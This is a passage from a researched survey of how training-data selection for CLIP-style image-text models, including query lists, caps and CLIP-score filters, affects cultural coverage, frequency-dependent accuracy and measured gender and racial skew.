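| GeoDE (objects) | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Dollar Street (country) | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| GeoDE (country) | 43.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs significantly improved results on the cultural tests, but not on the standard Western tests taken together. Most of the improvement was in guessing the country, and recognition of household objects rose by only 1.2 points.

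Wang and colleagues say the larger data also reduced differences in accuracy between groups. That holds for regions in GeoDE but hardly for income in Dollar Street. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes went from 29.9 to 29.0 points for their smallest model, from 29.8 to 30.4 for the middle one and from 33.0 to 32.1 for the largest. Translating captions in the "No Filter" experiment narrowed the gap by more than five times as much, with a tenth of the training.

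They also compared models trained on three corpora of 5 billion pairs to see what quality filters do. One corpus was a random sample of English pairs, one held the English pairs whose image and text matched best according to OpenAI's CLIP, and one was selected with their own classifier. The model trained on the CLIP-filtered corpus averaged 77.9% on the Western tests, against 76.8% for the random sample, but 45.0% against 50.5% on the cultural tests. With their own classifier, the cultural average fell to 38.2%. Again, the drop was mainly in guessing countries. Accuracy at recognising Dollar Street objects was 50.6% with the random sample, 48.6% with CLIP's selection and 52.9% with the classifier's, so a filter can remove most clues to where a picture was taken without making household objects harder to recognise.

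Training on more data does help some languages that are rare in the collection. Tens of millions of people in southern India speak Telugu, but it appears on only 0.036% of the pages. Wang and colleagues tested their middle-sized model on finding the right Telugu caption for a photograph in Crossmodal-3600. It succeeded 3.9% of the time after training on 1 billion pairs, 23.3% with 10 billion and 30.3% with 100 billion.

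They then raised each of seven languages to 1% of the training examples. Average accuracy rose from 25.0% to 29.9% in those languages and fell from 54.6% to 54.3% in the others. Swahili gained most on finding the right caption for a photograph, rising from 20.5% to 34.2%. Hindi, already at 0.27% of the data, did not gain on that task. The model's recognition of Dollar Street objects did not improve (51.0% before, 50.8% after).

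This approach is limited for a language as rare as Māori. Māori appears on 0.001% of pages, so the 100 billion pairs include about a million with Māori text, and raising its share to 1% meant showing the model each of them about a thousand times. The model then found the right photograph for a Māori caption 3.8% of the time, up from 0.4%.

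## Filtering by a trained model's similarity score

LAION and DataComp kept the pairs whose image and caption a trained CLIP model scored as a good match, without using a query list or a cap. This CLIP-score filter does not use word frequency. Its effect on people and places that are rare on the English-language web depends on what the scoring model learned in training.

### The score and the cut-off

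The score is the cosine similarity of the image's vector *x* and the caption's vector *y*:

$$s=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Even genuine matches score well below 1. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) kept pairs that scored at least 0.3, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples. They also dropped duplicates, image files under 5 kilobytes and captions shorter than five characters, and ended with 413 million pairs.

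LAION-5B, a larger successor, used a cut-off of 0.28 for English captions and kept about 5 billion of 50 billion pairs. DataComp's makers instead ranked the 12.8 billion pairs in their CommonPool and took the top 30%. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that this put the cut-off at 0.281 with a small CLIP model and 0.243 with a large one. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same model. DataComp-1B, the corpus that DataComp's makers released, has about a billion pairs, far fewer than 30% of the pool, so they must have applied other rules as well.

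The filter uses the image, while MetaCLIP's program does not. MetaCLIP can keep a photograph of a car captioned "wedding", which the filter would probably reject. But the filter does not guarantee that pairs with rare names are kept. MetaCLIP keeps a photograph of injera, the Ethiopian flatbread, captioned "injera" if the word is an entry with fewer than 20,000 matches. The filter keeps the pair only if the scoring model already associates the word with pictures of the bread.

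The filter also does not limit how many pairs it keeps of a common subject. A pair's score does not depend on how many similar pairs are in the pool, so ten million well-captioned pictures of running shoes could all pass.

### What the filter may inherit from WebImageText

OpenAI trained the scoring model on WebImageText. If few captions there contained "injera", the model would probably give pictures of injera low scores, and the filter would discard more of them. A model trained on the filtered corpus would then have few pictures of injera to learn from too. A shortage in the unreleased WebImageText could therefore carry over into open corpora whose makers never used OpenAI's query list.

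That chain of events is an inference. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the things that score low were rare in WebImageText, and a vague caption or a blurred picture can also cause a low score. Hong and colleagues think it is plausible that the filter tends to reproduce the make-up of its own training data, but they say nobody can confirm this while the data are secret.

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that OpenAI's CLIP favours older events and is worse at matching recent pictures with their captions. A filter that inherited this weakness should reject recent pairs more often. Hong and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive had first recorded a million of the image addresses in CommonPool, and found that pass rates instead rose slightly from 2010 to 2024. This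 evidence is weak because the archive had a date for only 22.7% of the addresses, and a new address can hold an old picture.

### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues ran the filter on the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They used the large CLIP model with DataComp's cut-off of 0.243, and 3.84 million pairs passed. Because CommonPool does not record who is in a picture or where it comes from, they inferred groups from caption words, faces, the language of the text and web addresses, and calculated a pass rate for each group.

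| Group | Size in the sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12.8 million | 30% |
| English captions | 35,514 of 100,000 | 48% |
| Captions in other languages | 64,486 of 100,000 | about 20% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | – | 61% |
| Faces labelled female | 2,444 | 25% |
| Faces labelled male | 3,070 | 28% |

If the sample of 100,000 passed at the overall rate, the figure for other languages can be calculated from the rest of the table, and the English share of the data rose from 35.5% to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates. Among all languages with at least 100 captions, the more common ones tended to pass more often. A model that OpenAI trained on English would be expected to score other languages lower.

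To analyze faces, Hong and colleagues first used Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 images. Male labels outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before the filter and by 63.9% after it, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. The pass rates for male-labeled and female-labeled images differed by only 3.8 percentage points.

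The last two rows of the table come from a second method that uses CLIP's own vectors. Hong and colleagues matched each face to the most similar faces in the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 subjects had stated their own gender and race. This method gave a smaller gap in pass rates, 2.7 points. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large in about one sample in forty.

The gender gap also depends on age. Among faces that Rekognition judged to be under 20, female faces were more numerous and passed more often than male faces. Above 20 the pattern reversed, and older women had much lower pass rates than older men. An overall figure for women therefore combines higher pass rates for girls and young women with lower pass rates for older women.

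About 25% of female faces passed the filter, compared with 61% of pairs whose captions contain "woman" or "women", a different set of pairs. A caption that includes the word "woman" is in English and probably describes the picture, both of which raise the score. Many portraits have only a name or a file number as a caption. Counting words in captions would therefore suggest that the filter favours women, although counting faces suggests the reverse.

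Captions with the words "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. One possible reason is that these words often describe something the photograph does not show, as in a news story on marriage law illustrated with a courthouse. Hong and colleagues note that an earlier study of blocklists for text corpora found a similar pattern, although CLIP was not trained to detect offensive language.

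Stereotypes seem to affect the score as well. Captions with "queen" or "girl" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned women, and captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men.

The country domains with the lowest pass rates were mostly non-Western. News sites from the United States and Britain passed much more often than those from elsewhere. Stock photography had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 points ahead of the next. Stock agencies sell pictures by describing exactly what is in them, so their captions suit the filter well. Family photographs on personal blogs rarely come with such descriptions.

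### Results that complicate the picture

In the audit, faces that the second method labelled Black passed the filter most often, even though earlier research found that CLIP misclassified pictures of Black people as non-human more often than pictures of other groups. Latino faces had the next-highest pass rate, followed by White and Asian faces. The pass rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women. White faces were the largest group before the filter, at 66.8% of the images, but had the second-lowest pass rate.

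A group's image-text pairs can pass the filter at a high rate and still be unflattering. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the perceived gender and race of 200 million people in that CLIP-filtered corpus, and found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. The labels cover only pairs that had passed the filter, so they cannot show whether the filter strengthened this link or preserved it.

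The difference between Western and non-Western sources also shrank when Hong and colleagues compared only English captions, so much of the gap was due to language. Among English captions, some non-Western sources had high pass rates, though many still had low ones. Unexpectedly, captions that mentioned better-paid or more prestigious occupations passed slightly less often, but Hong and colleagues consider this effect too small to interpret.

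They caution that Rekognition sorts everyone into male or female and makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. The second method measures how CLIP classifies a face, not how the person would describe themselves. In a check on 160 faces with known answers, this method identified race correctly for 90.6% of all faces but only 65% of Latina women. Human labelers also disagreed when Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the race of those shown in 648 images. Their agreement was 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Labeling errors can hide real differences between groups or create false ones.

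Hong and colleagues also warn against reading the pass rates as cause and effect. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites that write good alt text, which would raise their pass rate even if the filter were unbiased. Isolating the effect of the group would require changing who is in a picture and leaving everything else the same, which the audit did not do. Its results are still enough to describe what the filter did to this pool and the corpus that resulted.

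### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues call it "exclusion amplification" when a filter removes already scarce groups at a higher rate than common ones. The table shows an invented example in which a filter keeps 30% of a pool of 10,000 image-text pairs from three regions.

| Region | Pairs in pool | Share of pool | Pass rate | Pairs kept | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 8,000 | 80% | 32% | 2,560 | 85.3% |
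| Valley | 1,500 | 15% | 24% | 360 | 12.0% |
| Hills | 500 | 5% | 16% | 80 | 2.7% |

Before the filter, Coast has 16 pairs for every one from Hills. Afterwards it has 32, because its pass rate is twice as high. A filter amplifies an imbalance only when the larger group passes at a higher rate. If Coast had passed at a lower rate than Hills, its lead would have shrunk, as the lead of White over Black faces did in the audit. The audit found amplification for languages and for gender overall, but not consistently for race.

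A stricter cut-off makes the effect stronger. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with one average a fifth of a standard deviation below the other. A cut-off that keeps 50% of the higher-scoring group keeps 42% of the lower-scoring group. If it keeps 30% of the higher-scoring group, it keeps 23% of the lower, and if it keeps 10%, it keeps about 7%. The ratio between the pass rates grows from 1.2 to 1.4. LAION-5B's makers kept about a tenth of their pairs, so their filter may have changed the balance between groups more than the audit suggests, if the scores in their pool were similarly distributed.

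MetaCLIP's cap has the opposite effect on rare words, but it can still amplify the exclusion of a group whose captions rarely contain those words.

Developers can limit the damage by not discarding any pairs permanently. Nicolicioiu and colleagues train a new CLIP model on the whole pool, without using an outside model. They use it to pick the best-scoring 30% or 40% of pairs, then continue training on a mixture in which those pairs count twice and the others once. Then they repeat the process. In the invented example, with the same pass rates, Hills would make up about 4.5% of the mixture, compared with 2.7% after the hard filter and 5% in the pool.

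They chose the mixture because a model that trains only on the pairs it scores highest may end up with a biased set of easy examples. In tests on 11.5 million CommonPool pairs, their method produced better models than training on all the pairs or on those that OpenAI's CLIP selected. Their filter cannot inherit anything from WebImageText, but it still learns from whatever is most common in the pool.

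### What the filter does to accuracy

Groups that lose pictures do not necessarily lose the most accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared random English pairs, CLIP-filtered English pairs and pairs selected with their own classifier. They found that CLIP filtering clearly worsened results on cultural tests as a whole, but its effects on rich and poor households differed from what one would expect from the audit.

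| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP-filtered | Own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, income up to $200 a month | 33.0% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Dollar Street, income above $1,998 | 65.7% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| GeoDE, Africa | 92.2% | 91.6% | 90.1% |
| GeoDE, Europe | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |

CLIP filtering lowered object recognition by 3.4 points in the richest homes and by less than one point in the poorest, so the gap between them narrowed from 32.7 to 30.1 points. The filter did not widen the gap between Africa and Europe on GeoDE either. The random and CLIP-filtered corpora were both in English, so the comparison excludes language differences, the largest source of unequal pass rates in the audit. Recognition in poor homes was also so low without the filter that it had less room to fall.

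The classifier did best on household objects and by far the worst on landmarks, even though Wang and colleagues had trained it on multilingual web data. Replacing OpenAI's model with a custom filter therefore doesn't guarantee diversity.

On one measure of gender skew, the model trained on CLIP-filtered pairs was less skewed than the one trained on random pairs. Wang and colleagues checked how often each model matched a random ImageNet picture with the label "Male" rather than "Female". The model trained on random English pairs was 31 points away from an even split, and the model trained on CLIP-filtered pairs was 14 points away. The second figure moved between 11 and 27 points during training, so its exact size means little, but it was below the unfiltered figure at every stage.

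### Is an explicit list less biased?

Xu and colleagues present MetaCLIP as an alternative to such filters. They call the CLIP-score filter a "hard blackbox filter" and argue that its users can't control its biases or improve it. They argue that starting from scratch with a list avoids bringing a filter's biases into the data. They also object to removing data by fixed rules, because a rule against captions with fewer than five characters would throw out "dog". LAION-400M's recipe includes that rule, which also removes a portrait captioned "Amit" and a dish captioned "naan".

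A word list is easier to inspect than a trained model's filter. Anyone with MetaCLIP's list can look up whether a people or a town is on it before selecting any pairs. To find out how the filter treats the same name, they have to score pairs that contain it, and the result can't easily be explained from the model's parameters. But Hong and colleagues showed that outsiders can still measure what such a filter does if the pool is open. Outsiders have neither the list nor the pool for WebImageText.

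The argument is weaker as a claim about bias. Xu and colleagues say that CLIP's method minimises "explicit/implicit priors from humans", meaning people's built-in assumptions. But the list reflects what Wikipedia's volunteers chose to write about, what its readers looked up and what WordNet's lexicographers recorded, and those choices favour some regions and, among biographies, men. Xu and colleagues also describe the method as needing no machine-learning models, yet MetaCLIP relies on a language identifier, which makes its own errors. MetaCLIP replaces biases that are hard to see with others that are easier to find, but developers still have to look for them.

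The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. The small model trained on LAION-400M reached 60.0% on ImageNet, about the same as when trained on MetaCLIP's matched pairs without the cap (60.8%). The cap therefore accounts for most of MetaCLIP's lead, though the two datasets also came from different pools.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found little difference in social bias between the two methods when they tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They measured, for example, whether a model's vectors for European American names and faces lie closer to pleasant words and pictures than its vectors for African American ones do. They estimated how much each family of training data adds to such associations, compared with Conceptual 12M, a corpus whose makers replaced people's names with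 a general word.

| Training data | How its makers selected pairs | Added association |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP | Word list and cap | 0.314 |
| LAION | CLIP-score filter | 0.333 |
| WebImageText | Word list and cap | 0.351 |
| DataComp | CLIP-score filter and other rules | 0.360 |
| WebLI | Minimal filtering | 0.387 |
| DFN | Network trained to filter data | 0.608 |

The first four values are too close to favour either method. DFN's value is noticeably higher, and Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering by neural networks makes social bias worse. However, their estimate averages tests about people with tests of whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. On the flower and instrument tests, models with higher general accuracy show stronger associations, and DFN was designed to produce accurate models. Part of its high value may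 therefore come from these tests rather than from social bias.

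## How often a concept appears and how well models recognise it

A query list, a cap or a filter changes how many training pairs show a given concept. How much that hurts a group depends on how closely a model's accuracy follows the number of pairs. Researchers have measured this relationship for thousands of objects, animals and scenes, but for very few cultures or named people.

### Counting a concept

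Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five open corpora of 3 million to 400 million pairs. They took the concepts from 27 standard tests, using category names, such as "tench" (a fish), and nouns from captions or prompts, such as "hat".

The researchers reduced each word in the captions to its dictionary form, then searched the captions for each concept. For a name of several words, they accepted any caption that contained all of them, so a caption about a swallow on a river bank could count towards "bank swallow", a bird. They used a tagging model, RAM++, to decide which of the 4,029 concepts each image showed. A concept's frequency is the number of image-text pairs in which both the caption and the image contain it.

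Captions often don't match their images. In YFCC-15M, a corpus of Flickr photographs, 36.5% of captions had no concept in common with their image. In LAION-400M the share was 5.3%, probably because its makers had already used CLIP to remove poor matches. Udandarao and colleagues checked 200 pairs from each corpus by eye and got similar figures, 40.5% and 7%.

In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues counted captions only but allowed for synonyms. They asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept, such as "running shoes" for sneakers, and searched the captions for all of them. They then used a language model, Llama 2, to read each caption and discard those that used a name in the wrong sense, such as captions about tiger sharks or Tiger Woods in a search for tigers.

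Which captions count as errors depends on which sense of a word the researcher wants. ImageNet has a category called "samoyed", and the definitions available for it included a white herding dog and a member of a people in northwestern Siberia. Parashar and colleagues chose the dog, which is what ImageNet's pictures show, so their method discards captions about the Samoyed people. A researcher counting pictures of the Samoyed people would have to keep those captions and discard the ones about dogs.

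Neither team could say how many pairs it missed, because the true counts are unknown. Udandarao and colleagues set their tagging model to avoid wrongly reporting concepts, even if it missed more of them. Random counting errors usually make the relation between frequency and accuracy look weaker than it is.

### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models trained on four of the corpora. They grouped concepts that appeared with similar frequency and averaged the models' zero-shot accuracy on each group across 17 classification tests.

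| Corpus and model | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-12M, medium | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| LAION-400M, small | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| LAION-400M, large | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

From the second column of figures on, each column covers concepts with ten times as many pairs as the one before, and accuracy rises by a roughly similar number of points each time. If *f* is the number of pairs, accuracy is approximately

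$$A(f)=a+b\log_{10}f$$

Here *a* is the accuracy for a concept with a single pair and *b* is the gain from multiplying the pairs by ten. For the small LAION-400M model, accuracy rises 18.6 points over three tenfold steps, so *b* is about 6.2. For a concept with 100 pairs and an accuracy of 53%, the formula gives about 59% at 1,000 pairs and 65% at 10,000. The first gain of six points takes 900 more pairs and the next takes 9,000. Doubling the pairs adds less than two points, and a gain of ten points takes about 41 times as many pairs.

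The straight line is an approximation. For the small LAION-400M model, accuracy rose in steps of 4.1, 5.4 and 9.0 points. The slope for CC-12M is steeper, at about 10.5 points per tenfold increase in word frequency. In the two smallest corpora, accuracy dips for some of the most common words. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that these words are often ambiguous, like "watch", or very broad, like "dog".

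The LAION-400M models did slightly better on concepts with no matching pairs than on those with one to ten. The count must have missed some pairs for the zero-count concepts, and the models may also have learned from related concepts. Udandarao and colleagues left the zero-count concepts out of their main analysis, and the trend remained when they included them.

Common concepts may have more training pictures that resemble the test pictures, which could explain why models recognise them better. To check this, the researchers tested a model trained on 150 million pairs, from which another team had removed the 50 million images most similar to test images. Its accuracy was much lower overall, but it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. The same was true of models trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts. The pattern also held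 with different prompts, with counts from captions alone or images alone, and with two modified training methods.

Even with these controls, the line compares different concepts and does not show how accuracy on one concept changes as its pairs increase. Many of the rarest concepts in these tests are bird species and aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart however many pictures a model has trained on, so part of the slope may come from difficulty. The line also relates accuracy to the number of distinct pairs, so it provides little evidence about the effect of repeating pairs, which is how a cap raises a tail entry's share.

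### A test of the rarest concepts

To test models directly on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built a set called Let It Wag! from 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the Airbus A310 and a bird called Cassin's finch. They collected 130,000 pictures posted after January 2023, to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. These are the scores of large CLIP models (ViT-L/14).

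| Training corpus | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebImageText | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 points |
| LAION-400M | 72.7% | 46.6% | 26.2 points |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 76.2% | 52.8% | 23.4 points |
| MetaCLIP, larger corpus | 79.2% | 57.5% | 21.7 points |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2% | 63.0% | 16.2 points |

Udandarao and colleagues report drops of up to 20 points, but in their full results all five of OpenAI's models lose about 30. The large drop is consistent with rare things being scarce in WebImageText too. Concept frequencies in the open corpora also fit this, since they correlate between corpora at 0.63 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match) even though the corpora's makers selected image-text pairs in very different ways.

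DataComp used no query list or cap on words, yet its model scored 5.5 points higher than MetaCLIP's on rare concepts and the same on ImageNet. A cap therefore isn't necessary for recognising rare concepts, and may not be the best way to achieve it.

### Using a more common name

Parashar and colleagues found the same pattern with their own counts. CLIP models scored 60–80% on ImageNet overall but below 10% on more than ten of its categories, including the night snake. Across nine tests, a small model trained on LAION-400M averaged 52.5% on the least frequent fifth of each test's categories and 65.7% on the rest.

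They then changed only the labels, replacing each with its most frequent synonym in the training captions. For instance, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION-400M. Accuracy rose to 56.9% on rare categories and 67.8% on the others, with no further training. So some of the low accuracy on rare categories comes from testing the model with a rare name for something it can recognise under a more common name.

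In a further correction, Parashar and colleagues searched the LAION-400M training data for all of each concept's synonyms, collected about 500 image-text pairs per concept, and trained a simple classifier on top of the finished model. The classifier scored 56.0% on rare categories and 72.5% on the others. Both scores were higher than the original model's, but the gap between them grew from 13.2 to 16.5 points, even though the added data were balanced across concepts.

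For a people's name, the most frequent synonym may be one that outsiders chose. "Berber" is probably more common in English captions than "Amazigh", so the correction would probably replace "Amazigh" with the older name. A developer could use the older name to find pictures without displaying it. But a better label cannot help the model recognise something it has hardly trained on under any name.

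Synonyms also weaken the claim that the query list balances concepts. Parashar and colleagues point out that MetaCLIP has separate entries for "sneaker" and "running shoes", so the same kind of shoe can have up to 20,000 pairs under each entry. More than half of MetaCLIP's entries have fewer than 50 pairs.

### Why CLIP tolerates imbalance

An ordinary image classifier, trained on images labelled with a fixed set of categories, tends to favour the categories that appeared most often in its training data. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that this tendency is much weaker in CLIP. They ranked ImageNet's categories once by frequency in the training data and once by the model's accuracy. The two rankings agreed less for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers, and less still for CLIP models trained on more data.

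Wen and colleagues mainly attribute CLIP's weaker bias towards common categories to its training in batches. An ordinary classifier with 1,000 categories compares every training image with all 1,000 labels, including all the common ones. CLIP compares an image only with the texts in its batch. In a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr captions, only about 600 of the 1,000 categories appear, so a picture of something rare is not compared with many of the common categories. Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by training ordinary classifiers that compared each image with a random subset of the labels. This made the classifiers' guesses much less skewed towards common categories, to about the same level as a CLIP model trained on captions like "a photo of a tench".

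CLIP models trained on the photographer's title, description and tags were more accurate than those trained on formulaic captions, and their accuracy depended less on how often a concept appeared in the training data. If most of a group's photographs have captions of only one or two words, their scarcity may therefore reduce a model's accuracy on that group more than it would with descriptive captions.

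Wen and colleagues cut some categories in a set of about 450,000 image-text pairs to a single image or none, and a CLIP model trained on the set from scratch failed to recognise them. The model did much better when they gave it the text encoder of an existing CLIP model, which had already learned the words from other data.

Accuracy varies widely between individual categories, even those with equally few matching captions. In YFCC-15M, 29 of ImageNet's categories have fewer than ten matching captions, but a CLIP model trained on that corpus classified at least half the pictures correctly in 12 of them. The model scored 72% on "potter's wheel" and 6% on "curly-coated retriever", which had one matching caption each. It scored 48% on the kuvasz, a Hungarian dog, for which Wen and colleagues found no matching captions, though they warn that their search may have missed some.

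### Whether the findings conflict

The measurements are compatible because Udandarao and colleagues average many concepts of similar frequency, which hides how much those concepts differ in accuracy, while Wen and colleagues rank individual categories. For example, ten concepts with 100 image-text pairs each could have accuracies of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and ten concepts with 1,000 pairs each could score five points higher, from 10% to 100%. Average accuracy would rise from 50% to 55% with frequency, but if each rarer concept were compared with each more common one, the rarer concept would have the higher accuracy in 45 of the 100 comparisons.

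Wen and colleagues also find that models are, on average, less accurate on rare categories. In models trained on 400 million image-text pairs or more, accuracy on birds, flowers and satellite images still depends on frequency. Udandarao and colleagues included birds and flowers in the tests they averaged.

Researchers disagree about how much frequency explains. Udandarao and colleagues write in their subtitle that it "determines" performance. Wen and colleagues think other causes matter more on ImageNet, where some categories are harder than others and a few, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", can hardly be told apart. Given their examples, "determines" is too strong a word for any single concept. Likewise, the rarity of a group's name is weak evidence of how a model will perform for that group, though it is better evidence about many such groups taken together.

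### From objects to groups of people

Findings that models recognise rare objects less well extend to rare groups of people only if a group is the kind of concept researchers have counted, captions name the group, and pictures of its members look different from other pictures. Critics of word-based selection often argue from the findings on objects that models must also recognise rare groups less well.

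Groups of people mostly don't fit the definition of a concept. A model should label a picture of a tench "tench", but few people want it to label a stranger "Hausa". They want it to recognise a Hausa family's clothes, food and kitchen as accurately as anyone else's, and these are separate concepts with their own frequencies. Country names are a partial exception. The 17 classification tests include Country211, which tests whether a model can name the country where a photograph was taken, but Udandarao and colleagues publish only averages over all the tests, so their results don't show how accuracy changes with frequency for countries alone.

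Captions often don't name the group a pictured person belongs to. The makers of CC-3M removed proper nouns, so its captions should lack the names of particular peoples even when the pictures show them. Counting people in the pictures avoids this problem for some groups. Girrbach and colleagues labelled 42% of the people detected in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women. They labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. But more than half of the people detected had no visible sign of race or ethnicity that the labelling model could use, and no such method could identify a person's religion or membership of a small ethnic group.

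The large "unclear" share is also relevant to whether a group's photographs look different from everyone else's. A model can learn to recognise a bicycle or a smile from other people's photographs if the group's photographs look similar. When they look different, recognition depends on how often the unfamiliar object appears. For example, a count of "stove" includes steel cookers, so it doesn't show how rare clay hearths are. The rarity of such variants probably helps explain why accuracy on household objects rises so steeply with income, but nobody seems to have counted them separately.

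Even if a group did behave like an object category, a filter that halved its pairs would lower its accuracy by only two or three points at the slopes calculated above. A 30-point gap, about the size of that between the poorest and richest homes in Dollar Street, would require a 700- to 70,000-fold difference in frequency. Pictures of clay hearths and steel cookers may well differ that much on the web, but a filter that passes one group half as often as another adds only a small part of the accuracy gap.

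### Studies of cultures and named people

Few studies seem to have compared frequency with accuracy for cultures, countries or named people, and the closest ones test text-to-image generators rather than models that recognise images.

Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, chose 300 items from 64 countries, with 50 each of foods, garments, celebrations, buildings, works of art and famous people. They counted how often each name appeared in the captions used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used the model to generate an image of each item from its name alone. Three people from the item's country rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the image was to show the item. The correlation between frequency and rating was 0.59 for food, 0.40 for celebrations, 0.34 for garments, 0.22 for famous people, 0.10 for buildings and 0.04 for art. With only 50 items of each kind, chance can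 easily produce correlations up to about 0.28, so the last three are consistent with no relation. Rege and colleagues suspect that the counts for art and buildings were mostly too small to show a pattern.

Region was a poor predictor of these results. Across three generators, items from the richer countries of the "Global North" scored at most 0.24 higher than the others on the five-point scale. In Rege and colleagues' average ratings of how well the pictures fitted the raters' own country, India scored 3.91, the United States 3.46, and Ukraine and Tunisia 1.74 each. The averages are unreliable for countries with only a few items, but they do not support using region as a stand-in for rarity in the training data.

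In a small study, Udandarao and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-Aesthetics for the names of 50,000 people from Wikidata and found only about 10,000 of them. They had Stable Diffusion draw portraits of 360 of the people whose names appeared, and six volunteers compared each portrait with a real photograph. Average accuracy rose with the logarithm of the name's frequency. Recognising a person from a photograph is a different task, which many developers deliberately prevent.

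Text-only models show a similar pattern. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) found that the more training documents there were about a culture's clothing, the more often a language model mentioned that clothing when writing about other cultures (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation for food was 0.72. Models may therefore be less accurate about cultures that are scarce in the training data partly because they substitute details from common ones.

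In the largest study of people in image-text data, Girrbach and colleagues measured association instead of accuracy. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated what share of the LAION-400M pictures captioned with that word showed women, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes or neither clearly. They then measured whether a CLIP model trained on the same corpus placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. The share of women accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's associations, depending on which pictures of people they used for the test. The relevant frequency here is how often a group appears together with a particular word, which a cap on single words does not control. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race and ethnicity, but too few of the pictures captioned with these words showed people who were not White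 to give a clear result.

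## Skew found in trained models and how far selection explains it

In LAION-400M, the words that accompany pictures of women and men predict much of what CLIP models trained on the dataset associate with each gender. OpenAI published the first tests for this kind of skew in 2021, together with CLIP.

### OpenAI's tests of 2021

OpenAI had CLIP classify 10,000 face photographs from FairFace using 21 labels. Fourteen of the labels combined one of FairFace's seven racial categories with a gender, so one of them always fitted the photograph. OpenAI therefore counted the other seven as errors: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

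| FairFace category | Given a non-human label | Given a crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black faces received a non-human label almost twice as often as those of the next group. White faces received crime labels most often, which would be unlikely if scarcity in WebImageText caused those labels. Competition between labels may be part of the reason. When OpenAI had CLIP classify faces only by race, it was right for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of all the others. If "White man" is a weak match for pictures of White men, CLIP can more easily choose a label that mentions no race, such as "suspicious person". OpenAI did not test this explanation.

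Men received crime labels more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%), and people under 20 more often than older people. With the original 21 labels, CLIP gave a crime or non-human label to 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9. When OpenAI added the label "child", the share fell to 4.3%. The share halved for those aged 10 to 19, from 29.5% to 14.7%, and hardly changed for adults. Most of the errors on small children therefore came from the lack of a suitable label. The 14.4% for Black faces covers all ages, and OpenAI published no breakdown by race and age together, so it is unclear how much of that figure the missing label explains.

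In another test OpenAI used CLIP to label photographs of members of the US Congress. CLIP got every member's gender right. Among labels to which CLIP gave a probability of at least 4%, the top ones for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When OpenAI lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A developer who shows users only the most probable label would not see these.

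### The same labels on later models

The non-human labels have largely disappeared from the results for later models. *DataComp* (2023) repeats OpenAI's test on its own models and reports that no group received such a label more than 0.1% of the time. The same models labelled 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women, which may be because the faces in their training images were blurred.

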